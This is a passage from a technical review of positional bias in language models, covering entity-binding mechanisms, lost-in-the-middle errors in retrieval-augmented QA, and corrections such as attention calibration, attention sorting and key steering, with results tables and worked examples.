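The researchers copied the final token's hidden state from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model fetches the answer. That hidden state comes from a question about Ann, whose pair was second and whose answer was pie. In the first prompt, each route now leads to a different word:

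- If the hidden state carries a place ("the second pair"), the model answers "jam".
- If it carries the word "Ann", the model answers "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model answers "pie".
- If the copied state has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

"Pie" is also the answer to the second prompt, so the researchers might have copied the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, they replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the hidden state at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the hidden state at the usual layer held a pointer, and the first prompt contained nothing for it to point to.

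### Place is sharp at the ends and blurred in the middle

The study tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It ran two of them on all ten tasks, which involved things like objects in boxes or musicians and their instruments, and the other seven on two tasks.

The most detailed results are for gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups of entities. When the copied place was at the beginning or end of the list, it almost entirely determined the output. When it was in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of outputs, and the word and pointer routes accounted for many of the others. Outputs that fitted none of the three routes became rarer with distance from the copied place, so the model often named an entity from a neighbouring group.

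All nine models showed the same overall pattern. The blurring grew with the number of groups. When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group prompt, the results still depended mainly on the number of groups, so longer text alone does not explain the blurring. Documents may behave differently, since Hutter and colleagues found that position mattered less with ten documents than with five.

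Overlapping hidden states are a likely reason for the blurring. A simple classifier could tell the first and last groups from the others, but the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list got longer.

### Combining the routes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized these results in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(i) = w_place × N(i; p, σ) + w_word (only if i = l) + w_pointer (only if i = r)

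Here p, l and r are the groups that the place, word and pointer routes select. N is a bell-shaped curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. The word and pointer weights also vary with position. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A toy example with invented weights shows what the width does. It sets w_place to 10, with σ at 0.5 for the first of 20 groups and 2 for the tenth. The last column adds a word route with a weight of 4 that selects the same group as the place route:

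| Probability | Place only, 1st group | Place only, 10th group | Place and word, 10th group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected group | 99% | 17% | 92% |
| Each adjacent group | 0.1% | 13% | 1.3% |

If the model used only position, it would usually miss the tenth group and often name an entity from a neighbouring group. A second mechanism that also favours the tenth group prevents most of these errors.

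To fit the real weights, the researchers averaged gemma-2-2b-it's output over 150 interventions for each combination of p, l and r, then held back part of the data for testing. They scored the match with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical:

| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| All three routes, blurred place | 0.95 |
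| All three routes, exact place | 0.85 |
| Blurred place only | 0.76 |
| Word and pointer only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact place only | 0.44 |

The first row is the paper's "95% agreement", which measures how closely the averaged distributions match, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts. The comparison still strongly supports blurring, because exact position alone does worse than assuming that every group is equally likely.

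Most of the neighbour errors appeared only because the researchers had made the routes disagree. In one of their tests, gemma-2-2b-it was 98% accurate on an unaltered prompt. When they made the place route agree with either the word or the pointer route, the model consistently gave the answer those two routes shared. A blurred place can cause errors in ordinary use only if something also weakens the other routes.

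### Filler between the facts

Longer text may make a model rely slightly more on position. In a task about which box holds which object, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the box-object groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The results for gemma-2-2b-it changed little at first, even when the prompt was ten times as long. With more filler, the model relied less on the word paired with the answer and slightly more on position. Unexplained answers from nearby positions also became slightly more common.

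At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal was still clear for the first group but almost absent for the rest of the first half of the list. It was stronger in the second half. The researchers suggest that a weakening word-based mechanism, combined with an increasingly noisy positional signal, might explain the lost-in-the-middle effect.

This explanation of why the middle does worse is plausible, but the longest prompts exceed the 8,192 tokens that Gemma 2 was designed to handle, which may cause some of the damage near the start. Veseli and colleagues likewise found that performance drops most for early material when the context window is full. The filler also contained no competing facts, whereas a distractor in a RAG prompt may mention the same people, prizes and dates as the gold document.

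### Models that rely less on place

How much a model relies on position depends partly on its positional encoding. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the interventions on 22 models with 20 entities per prompt. Thirteen apply RoPE the same way in every layer. The other nine are hybrids that vary the encoding between layers, for example by omitting it from some.

Place was the most common of the three routes in every uniform RoPE model and in none of the hybrids. Its share ranged from 22% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B. These shares exclude outputs that fit none of the routes, so they are not comparable with the 20% for the middle of Gemma 2's list.

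The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained with the same settings. In one version, some layers attended only to nearby tokens and used RoPE, while the others attended to the whole text without it. The place route determined 10.0% of this version's outputs, compared with 17.6% for ordinary RoPE. A classifier that predicted an item's place in the list from its hidden state was also less accurate for this version (82.7%) than for ordinary RoPE (94.8%). Limiting some layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the use of place when all layers kept RoPE.

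Relying on words instead of position improved question answering but made it harder to choose between similar keys. On texts of 16,000 tokens, the version without RoPE in some layers scored 43.4% on question answering, compared with 38.7% for ordinary RoPE. When it had to choose between four-word keys that had two words in common, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 84.6% for ordinary RoPE.

Hard distractors create a similar problem for the word route. Four of the five documents in the Nobel prompt are biographies of physicists who won the prize, so the words of the question fit several of them. A model that cannot tell the documents apart by their words might rely on position instead, which could be one reason position matters more when the distractors are hard. No one has yet tested this by running the interventions on real passages.

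### Neighbours or the ends?

The two accounts predict different sources of wrong answers. If the gold document is tenth of twenty and the ends of the list attract attention, wrong answers should come mostly from documents 1 and 20. If instead the model represents position imprecisely, they should come mostly from documents 9 and 11. Accuracy would drop in the middle either way, so an accuracy curve cannot distinguish the two accounts.

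Few studies of multi-document question answering record where wrong answers come from. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, for example, only checks whether each output matches the correct answer. Hsieh and colleagues came closest to the test described above. They found that wrong answers most resembled the first document, even after they shuffled the documents.

Liu, Gu and colleagues traced wrong answers to distractors, and their results also suggest that most of these were not neighbour errors. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the share of errors taken from a distractor rose from 20.8% with the gold document first to 37.6% with it in the middle and 41.8% with it last. These answers usually came from the first or second distractor in the search ranking. When the distractors are in rank order and the gold document is fifth of ten, its neighbours are the fourth and fifth distractors, so they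 cannot have supplied most of the wrong answers. However, this does not show that the first position caused the errors, because the top-ranked distractors are also the most similar to the gold document.

The test with the distractors in reverse order, described in the first section, separates the effect of rank from the effect of position. The top-ranked distractor was right beside the gold document, which was last, but it supplied only about a third of the copied answers expected from an even spread. The distractor in the first position supplied far more than its share.

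This experiment is not quite a fair test of blurring, because the positional signal in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists was sharp at the end. But a sharp signal should also have made the last position easy, and accuracy was lowest there. Blurring therefore explains neither the number of errors in the experiment nor the positions where they occurred.

Some other studies cannot distinguish the accounts because their prompts are too short. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models one correct and one incorrect document on biomedical questions. All six were more accurate with the correct document first, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B could be due to chance. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers. With only two documents, the wrong one is always both at an end of the list and next to the right one.

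### Where neighbour errors do appear

Neighbour errors are easier to find in lists of values. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which Yi-34B-200K, asked for the value of a given key, often returned a nearby value instead. The models it tested tended to place a quotation exactly one sentence away from its true location in a transcript. *LongReasonArena* (2025) describes a model that read item 74 of an array correctly, then gave the value of item 76 as item 75. In longer arrays, though, the more common failure was missing the right pair of values altogether.

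Even in lists, models do not always tend to confuse neighbouring entities. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of entities with a task assigned to each, then 256 tokens of unrelated text, then a question about one entity. They did not alter any hidden states, so the errors were not caused by intervention. An entity's position in the list helped predict whether a model would get its task wrong, but the wrong answers named a neighbour's task no more often than chance.

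This result weakens the case for blurring as a cause of ordinary errors but does not refute it. Accuracy in these lists was highest at the start and did not recover at the end, possibly because of the text before the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that the two settings are not directly comparable, and note that they tested place alone, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues predicted outputs from all three routes together. The lists may also have been too short for much blurring, since the 20% chance rate Ravulapalli and Chadha give for picking one particular wrong item would fit about five wrong items.

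### From templates to documents

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built all their prompts from templates. In two tasks, they varied the wording with twelve phrasings such as "is stored in box" and "ended up in box", and the results stayed the same. Other changes to the prompt may matter more. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested prompts saying that someone removed an object from a box. In Gemma models, this also made objects in other boxes less likely answers, in a pattern that suggested imprecise information about position. The pattern was weak or absent when the prompt included two worked examples.

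Real documents differ from these lists in more basic ways. Each template group contains two or three entities in a fixed order, and each entity appears only once, whereas a retrieved passage may name a dozen people and mention the winner several times. The model might then track the document's position among the retrieved documents, the sentence's position in the document or the name's position in the sentence, and blurring in each would produce different errors. The question may also share no words with the passage, which never happens in the templates and would weaken the word route.

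Both accounts could be right. Blurred positions in the middle might leave several documents with similar scores, and extra attention to the first document might then lead the model to choose it. The wrong answers would come from document 1, as Hsieh and colleagues observed, even though blurring helped cause them.

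## What happens when positional attention bias is subtracted, and what does that show about the cause?

Subtracting the positional part of the attention helps a model find and use a gold document in the middle of the list. In one test, the subtraction more than tripled how often the gold document was among the three highest-scoring documents. The original attention therefore already reflected the document's relevance, but positional bias toward other documents outweighed it. This result does not show what causes the bias, because the subtraction works the same way whatever the cause.

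### Splitting attention into relevance and position

Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the attention a document receives depends on its relevance and its place in the list, and rises with both. They checked this with Vicuna-7B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with 20 documents each. If the assumption is right, two rules should hold for any two documents and any two places:

- If document A gets more attention in first place than in tenth, document B does too. This held in 83% of comparisons.
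- If A gets more attention than B when both are tried in first place, it also does when both are tried in tenth. This held in 72% of comparisons.

Each rule would hold about half the time by chance. The second rule may fail more often because many distractors are about equally relevant, so small fluctuations can reverse their order.

The researchers then chose the simplest formula that fits the assumption:

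attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k) + noise

where k is the document's place. If the formula is right, the difference in attention between two documents should be the same in every place, because the bias cancels out. Over many pairs of documents and places, the rank correlation between the difference in one place and the difference in another was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the differences always came in the same order.

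They also tried a version in which position multiplies attention instead of adding to it:

log attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k) + noise

The correlation was 0.75, so the two versions fit about equally well, but they suggest different mechanisms. If position adds a constant to the attention logits, as in the first section's example, it multiplies the ratio between two attention weights. If some heads give a fixed share of their attention to the start of the list whatever it contains, they add a constant to the average weight there.

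A rank correlation does not distinguish well between these mechanisms because it ignores the size of the differences. If placing a passage first always doubled its attention weight, the differences between passages' weights in that position would also double, but their order would stay the same.

### Measuring the bias with a dummy document

To measure the bias, Hsieh and colleagues put the same dummy document in each place in turn. Its relevance stays the same, so apart from noise, any change in its attention must come from its position. Subtracting the dummy's attention from a real document's attention in the same place gives the calibrated attention:

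attention(document, k) − attention(dummy, k) = relevance(document) − relevance(dummy) + noise

The dummy's relevance lowers every document's score by the same amount, so it does not affect their ranking. The example below uses invented scores in arbitrary units:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 (gold) | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the document | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Attention to the dummy in the same place | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
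| Calibrated attention | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The gold document received the least attention of the three, but it now ranks first because it received twice as much attention as the dummy did in the same position.

If position multiplies attention, dividing by the dummy's score would be more accurate than subtracting it. Here, division gives 1.11, 2.00 and 1.14, so the gold document still ranks first. But if document 1 had a score of 0.65, subtraction would rank it above the gold document (0.20 against 0.15), while division would still rank the gold document first (2.00 against 1.44).

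The method takes a lot of computation because the dummy document has to be tried in every position. A prompt with 20 documents needs about 20 extra passes through the model. Hsieh and colleagues say they aimed to study the bias and expect others to find more efficient corrections.

### What the calibrated scores reveal

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether calibrated attention could pick out a gold document in the middle of the list. They ranked the documents in several ways and recorded how often the gold document was in the top three, a measure called Recall@3:

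| Ranking method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.364 | 0.205 |
| Asking the model whether each document is relevant | 0.552 | 0.401 |
| How likely the model finds the question, given the document | 0.685 | 0.582 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.743 | 0.683 |

Ordinary attention did only slightly better than chance, while calibrated attention did better than asking the model about each document separately. The dummy's scores contain no information about which document is gold, so that information must already have been in the ordinary attention. The model had distinguished the gold document from the distractors in most of these prompts, even though other documents received more attention.

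The ordinary attention ranking also understates what the model can use. With 20 documents and the gold document in tenth place, Vicuna-7B answered 47.3% of the questions correctly, although the gold document was in the top three by attention only 20.5% of the time. Some of those answers may have come from memory. In other cases, a few heads may have attended strongly to the gold document while the average over all heads was higher for other documents.

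### From a better ranking to better answers

To change the model's answers, Hsieh and colleagues redistributed its attention according to the calibrated scores. They first used softmax to turn the scores into a target share for each document:

α(k) = exp(c(k)/t) / Σ exp(c(l)/t), summed over all documents l

Here c(k) is the calibrated attention of document k, and t is the temperature, which controls how strongly the highest score dominates. They then rescaled the weight of every token in the document:

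new weight = old weight × C × α(k) / attention(document k)

The constant C keeps the total attention to all documents the same. Within each document, the tokens keep their weights relative to one another.

In the three-document example, a temperature of 0.05 gives the gold document 0.79 of the attention and the others 0.11 each. A temperature of 0.5 gives it 0.38 and the others 0.31 each. Before any correction, the gold document's share was 0.25.

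The researchers applied this in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, because changing earlier layers could make its output unstable. They tested Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B on Natural Questions and on SynthWiki, a set of questions about fictional people that Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) created for *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*. With 20 documents, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

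| Model and questions | Attention | Gold 1st | Gold 10th | Gold 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | Ordinary | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | Calibrated | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 |
| Tulu, Natural Questions | Ordinary | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 |
| Tulu, Natural Questions | Calibrated | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | Ordinary | 53.7 | 43.6 | 60.2 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | Calibrated | 57.8 | 51.2 | 68.8 |
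| Tulu, SynthWiki | Ordinary | 80.4 | 60.3 | 95.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | Calibrated | 82.2 | 75.2 | 96.1 |

Subtracting the bias raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points when the gold document was in the middle, a range that includes the tests with ten documents. Accuracy fell only for Vicuna on Natural Questions when the gold document came first, by 3.5 points with ten documents and 5.5 points with twenty.

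Calibration only partly flattened the curve, however. The gap between the best and worst of the three tested positions shrank from 22 points to 16 on average across the eight combinations of model, question set and number of documents. For Vicuna on SynthWiki, the gap grew slightly.

Calibration also helped when the researchers had already reordered the documents by the probability of the question given each document. Average accuracy rose in all eight combinations, by 0.3 to 4.9 points. But Tulu did better on Natural Questions with calibration alone than with both calibration and reordering (53.9% against 47.3% with 20 documents).

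### Subtraction or sharper attention?

The rescaling also concentrates more attention on the highest-scoring documents. Hsieh and colleagues set the temperature to 0.00005, so a document whose calibrated score is 0.0001 higher than another's gets exp(2), or 7.4 times, as much attention. With average weights of 0.0006 and 0.0005, the first document would have had only 1.2 times as much before rescaling.

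If subtraction helped only by removing positional bias, accuracy should rise least, or even fall, when the gold document is in a position the model already favoured. Vicuna's results on Natural Questions fit this prediction, because accuracy fell when the gold document was first. But on SynthWiki, where Vicuna already did best with the gold document last, accuracy in that position rose by 5.6 points with ten documents and 8.6 with twenty, slightly more than with the gold document in the middle. Sharper attention to the most relevant document would explain these gains better than removing the last position's advantage.

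A control could separate the two effects by applying the same softmax to the ordinary attention scores, without subtracting anything. In the three-document example at a temperature of 0.05, the shares would be:

| Version | Document 1 | Document 2 (gold) | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Sharpened without subtraction | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sharpened after subtraction | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

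Sharpening alone would increase the lead of whichever document was already ahead, so it should help a gold document in a favoured position and harm one in the middle. The gains in the middle would therefore be hard to explain without the subtraction. Hsieh and colleagues did not test sharpening without subtraction, which would show how much of the gain elsewhere comes from sharpening.

Other work suggests that sharper attention can help if the model trains with it. *Learning to Focus* (2025) lowers the softmax temperature inside the attention layers to either a fixed or a learned value. It reports significant gains on long-context tasks, including retrieval-augmented generation. When Peysakhovich and Lerer kept only the largest attention weights in models not trained this way, performance dropped severely.

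### A cheaper baseline and newer models

The baseline can also come from changing the question instead of the document. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, add up the attention each document receives from the words of the question. They then replace the question with "N/A", measure again and subtract the second score from the first. This takes two passes through the model, regardless of the number of documents. Because the documents come before the question, the second pass can reuse most of the computation from the first. They put the overhead at about 30%.

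The method compares each document with itself, so subtracting this baseline removes both positional bias and any attention that the document's text attracts regardless of the question, such as attention to punctuation. It only ranks documents and does not change the attention that the model uses to write an answer.

Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, tested how much order still matters after this subtraction. They took 80 questions from each of two sets of scientific and medical documents and ranked the documents for each question in five different input orders. On SciFact, the set of scientific claims, the results were:

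| Model | Ranking quality, ordinary | Calibrated | Agreement between orders, ordinary | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.580 | 0.649 | 0.285 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.361 | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.437 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.548 | 0.655 | 0.253 | 0.428 |

nDCG measures ranking quality and is 1 when the most relevant documents come first. Kendall's τ measures agreement between the rankings produced from two input orders. It is 1 when the rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated.

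Calibration improved both measures in all three models, but agreement stayed well below 1. Karypis and colleagues conclude that calibration reduces positional bias without eliminating it. Some of the remaining disagreement may be harmless, because irrelevant documents with almost equal scores can swap ranks without affecting the top of the ranking. But shuffling also changes what each document's tokens can attend to, so the model may represent the same document differently in different orders, and a fixed bias for each position cannot account for that.

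Subtraction did serious harm in one of the same study's tests, where each question came with a long description of the user and what they needed. The baseline prompt replaced the question with "N/A" but kept the description, so the model still attended more to the documents that suited the user. Subtracting this baseline lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ranking quality from 0.677 to 0.228. Subtracting a baseline that also left out the description raised it to 0.810.

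A baseline must be independent of relevance. Otherwise, subtracting it removes part of what the subtraction is meant to reveal. The dummy document used by Hsieh and colleagues meets this condition only if the question does not make it look more relevant in some positions than in others.

### Sorting instead of subtracting

Peysakhovich and Lerer had earlier used the same two facts, that attention favours some positions and that a relevant document gets more attention than an irrelevant one in the same position. They moved the relevant document to a position that attention favours instead of removing the bias.

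SynthWiki is a set of one-paragraph biographies written by GPT-4. Their subjects are invented so that models cannot answer from memory. The longest prompts contained about 180 biographies, or 30,000 tokens. In the open models whose attention was examined, the end of a long prompt received far more attention than the middle, and the beginning received slightly more than the middle.

Their method, attention sorting, has three steps:

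1. The model generates one token of its answer, and the researchers record the attention to each document.
2. They sort the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last.
3. They repeat the first two steps as often as needed, then let the model answer from the final order.

One round of sorting may not be enough. Suppose there are 100 documents, and position adds 0.1 to a document's attention score for every place further down the list. The gold document has a relevance of 4 and all the others have 0. In tenth place it scores 5, which is higher than the scores of only the documents in roughly the first 50 places, so sorting moves it to about place 50. There it scores 9, so the second round moves it to about place 90, and the third moves it to the end. Subtracting the positional bias before sorting would move it to the end in one round.

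Peysakhovich and Lerer found a similar pattern. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for questions on long texts matched Claude-2 after sorting and gained little after the second round. Two other models based on Llama 2 kept improving for up to five rounds, and their accuracy on the longest prompts more than doubled. Yi and colleagues later used positional preferences in a similar way, but measured each model's preferences in advance.

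In the comparison by Hsieh and colleagues, attention sorting had higher average accuracy than calibration in five of the eight combinations. On SynthWiki with 20 documents, sorting raised Tulu's average from 78.8% to 94.2%, while calibration raised it to 84.5%. On Natural Questions with 20 documents, sorting lowered Tulu's average from 46.3% to 44.6%, while calibration raised it to 53.9%. Sorting ranks the documents by uncorrected attention, and the distractors in Natural Questions are close enough to the question to compete with the gold document. This cannot fully explain Tulu's result, because sorting did better than calibration for Vicuna on the same questions.

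### Does subtraction make repeated sorting unnecessary?

Peysakhovich and Lerer suggested in a footnote that correcting for the bias at each position might replace repeated sorting, but they doubted that one correction would suit different tasks or even different questions. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper, and the human authors reviewed it.

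The method estimates the bias from the prompt itself, so it needs no dummy document. It assumes that nearly all the documents are irrelevant, excludes the few that receive the most attention, and fits a curve to the typical attention the rest receive at each part of the list. It then subtracts this curve from the documents' scores, or divides the scores by it, and sorts the documents once.

Tang and colleagues used SynthWiki prompts of about 28,000 tokens, with 600 test examples for each model. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

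| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round of ordinary sorting | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round with the bias removed | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds of ordinary sorting | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The LLaMA result provides little evidence about the correction, because one ordinary round already put the gold document at an average position of 164.9 out of about 166, leaving almost nothing to correct.

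The YaRN results are more informative. Removing the bias gained 8.7 points over ordinary sorting, but five rounds of sorting gained another 14.8. The researchers also chose the correction's settings on the same examples they used for the final test, which should have made the correction look better than it is. They conclude that repeated sorting has benefits beyond correcting positional bias.

Another explanation is that the method estimated YaRN's bias poorly. If the corrected scores left the gold document some way from the end, further rounds of sorting could still have moved it closer. The paper reports the document's final position for LLaMA but not for YaRN, so its results neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out.

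The correction also changes only the order of the documents, and YaRN's attention is as biased as before when it generates its answer. Hsieh and colleagues changed the attention that produced the answer, so the shortfall in YaRN is not evidence that their kind of correction fails. The gain on YaRN does not directly support subtraction either, because it came from dividing the scores by the estimated bias. For LLaMA, the researchers did subtract the bias, but accuracy was the same as after one round of ordinary sorting.

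### Steering attention towards the middle

Sorting changes both a document's position and the attention it receives, so it cannot show which change improves the answer. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) increased attention to chosen passages without moving the documents.

Their method, SEKA, changes the keys of the chosen tokens. To find out which part of a key reflects relevance, the researchers compared the keys of the same words after a question about them and after an unrelated question. In some heads, the keys shifted in a consistent direction. SEKA enlarges the part of each key that lies along such directions. In its simplest form:

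new key: k′ = k + gPk

new attention logit = q · k / √d + g × (q · Pk / √d)

Here P is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key that reflects relevance, and g sets the strength. The second term raises the logit most for tokens where that part of the key already matches the query.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on prompts of 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Without steering, accuracy followed the usual U-shaped curve, lowest when the answer was in the middle. When the researchers steered attention towards passages 5 to 25, accuracy rose substantially for answers in the middle and became highest there.

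The effect depended on how many heads they steered. Qwen3-8B has 288 sets of keys across its layers, and steering 41 to 48 of them roughly flattened the curve without much loss at either end. The study plots these results but does not list the accuracy at each position.

This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between attention and answers. The gold passage had the same text, neighbours and position number with and without steering, so the change in accuracy must have come from the edited keys. This does not prove that weak attention caused the original dip, because enough extra attention might make up for a disadvantage that arose some other way.

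SEKA also changes more than the final token's attention. Tokens in later passages attend to the edited keys too, so information from the middle may reach the answer through those passages. The experiment therefore shows that attention within the prompt matters, but not which tokens' attention is needed.

### What happens when every passage gets the boost

Li and colleagues also steered all 30 passages at once. This slightly worsened the lost-in-the-middle effect. Accuracy usually rose most at the beginning or end, while in the middle it rose less or fell.

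The formula suggests why. Suppose the relevant parts of two keys contribute 5 and 3 to the logits, and the first has an advantage because of its position. With g = 0.2, these become 6 and 3.6. The gap grows from 2 to 2.4, so the first token gets 11 times as much attention as the second, up from 7.4 times. Boosting every passage therefore sharpens attention and can strengthen an existing bias.

This comes close to the control missing from the calibration experiment, though the models and methods differ. Boosting relevance in general did not fix the problem with middle passages, but boosting it only in the middle did. Sharpening alone is therefore less likely to explain the gains that Hsieh and colleagues found for middle passages.

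Another comparison fits less well with the simple idea that more attention is enough to improve accuracy. An older method called PASTA multiplies the attention weights of chosen tokens by a constant and then rescales all the weights, which is equivalent to adding the same amount to the logit of every chosen token. When applied to the middle passages, PASTA generally lowered accuracy relative to the unaltered model at all three model sizes.

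PASTA gives the same boost to every token in the chosen passages, including tokens in distractors, whereas SEKA favours tokens that match the question. This might explain the difference, although a different choice of heads or a weaker boost might also have improved PASTA's results. Li and colleagues did not compare SEKA with the calibration method because the calibration code was not available.

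### What a successful correction says about the cause

The calibration formula puts all of a place's advantage into one term. If several mechanisms contribute to it, the term is their sum:

bias(k) = mask(k) + positional encoding(k) + sink(k) + learned preference(k)

The dummy document measures only the total positional bias. Suppose its score is 0.45 when it is placed first. The mask might supply 0.40 of this and the sink 0.05, or the reverse, and the subtraction would give the same result. The mechanisms may also interact instead of adding up, which would make them even harder to separate. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the root cause, and suggest it could lie in the training text, the architecture or the way training adjusts the model.

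The calibrated scores ranked the gold document in the top three 68% of the time, so a failure to recognise relevant documents in the middle cannot explain most of these cases. The model must usually detect the document's relevance but give other positions enough extra attention to outweigh it. In the remaining 32%, the model may have failed to recognise the document, or the formula may have described its attention poorly.

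Position can also bias a model's answer when its attention is on the right item. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) reports this in models that choose one of several images. Position biased the attention scores too. With four images, choosing the one with the most attention gave 42.4% accuracy, which rose to 64.4% after a fixed correction for the attention each position tends to receive.

If retrieved documents behave the same way, even a perfect correction of attention would leave some position bias in the answers. This could explain part of the 16-point gap that remained after calibration. The gap could also come from the first 16 layers, which the method left unchanged, or from errors in measuring the bias.

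The dummy document could still help separate the causes if researchers measured the attention it receives at each position before and after weakening one suspected mechanism. They could scale a positional channel, as Yu and colleagues did, or weaken the documents' link to the initial token, as Qiang and colleagues did. If the dummy's attention then varied less with position, that mechanism would account for some of the bias, and the size of the reduction would show roughly how much. Because the dummy's text stays the same, this estimate would not depend on whether the intervention also made the model better at recognising relevant documents. None of these studies made that measurement.
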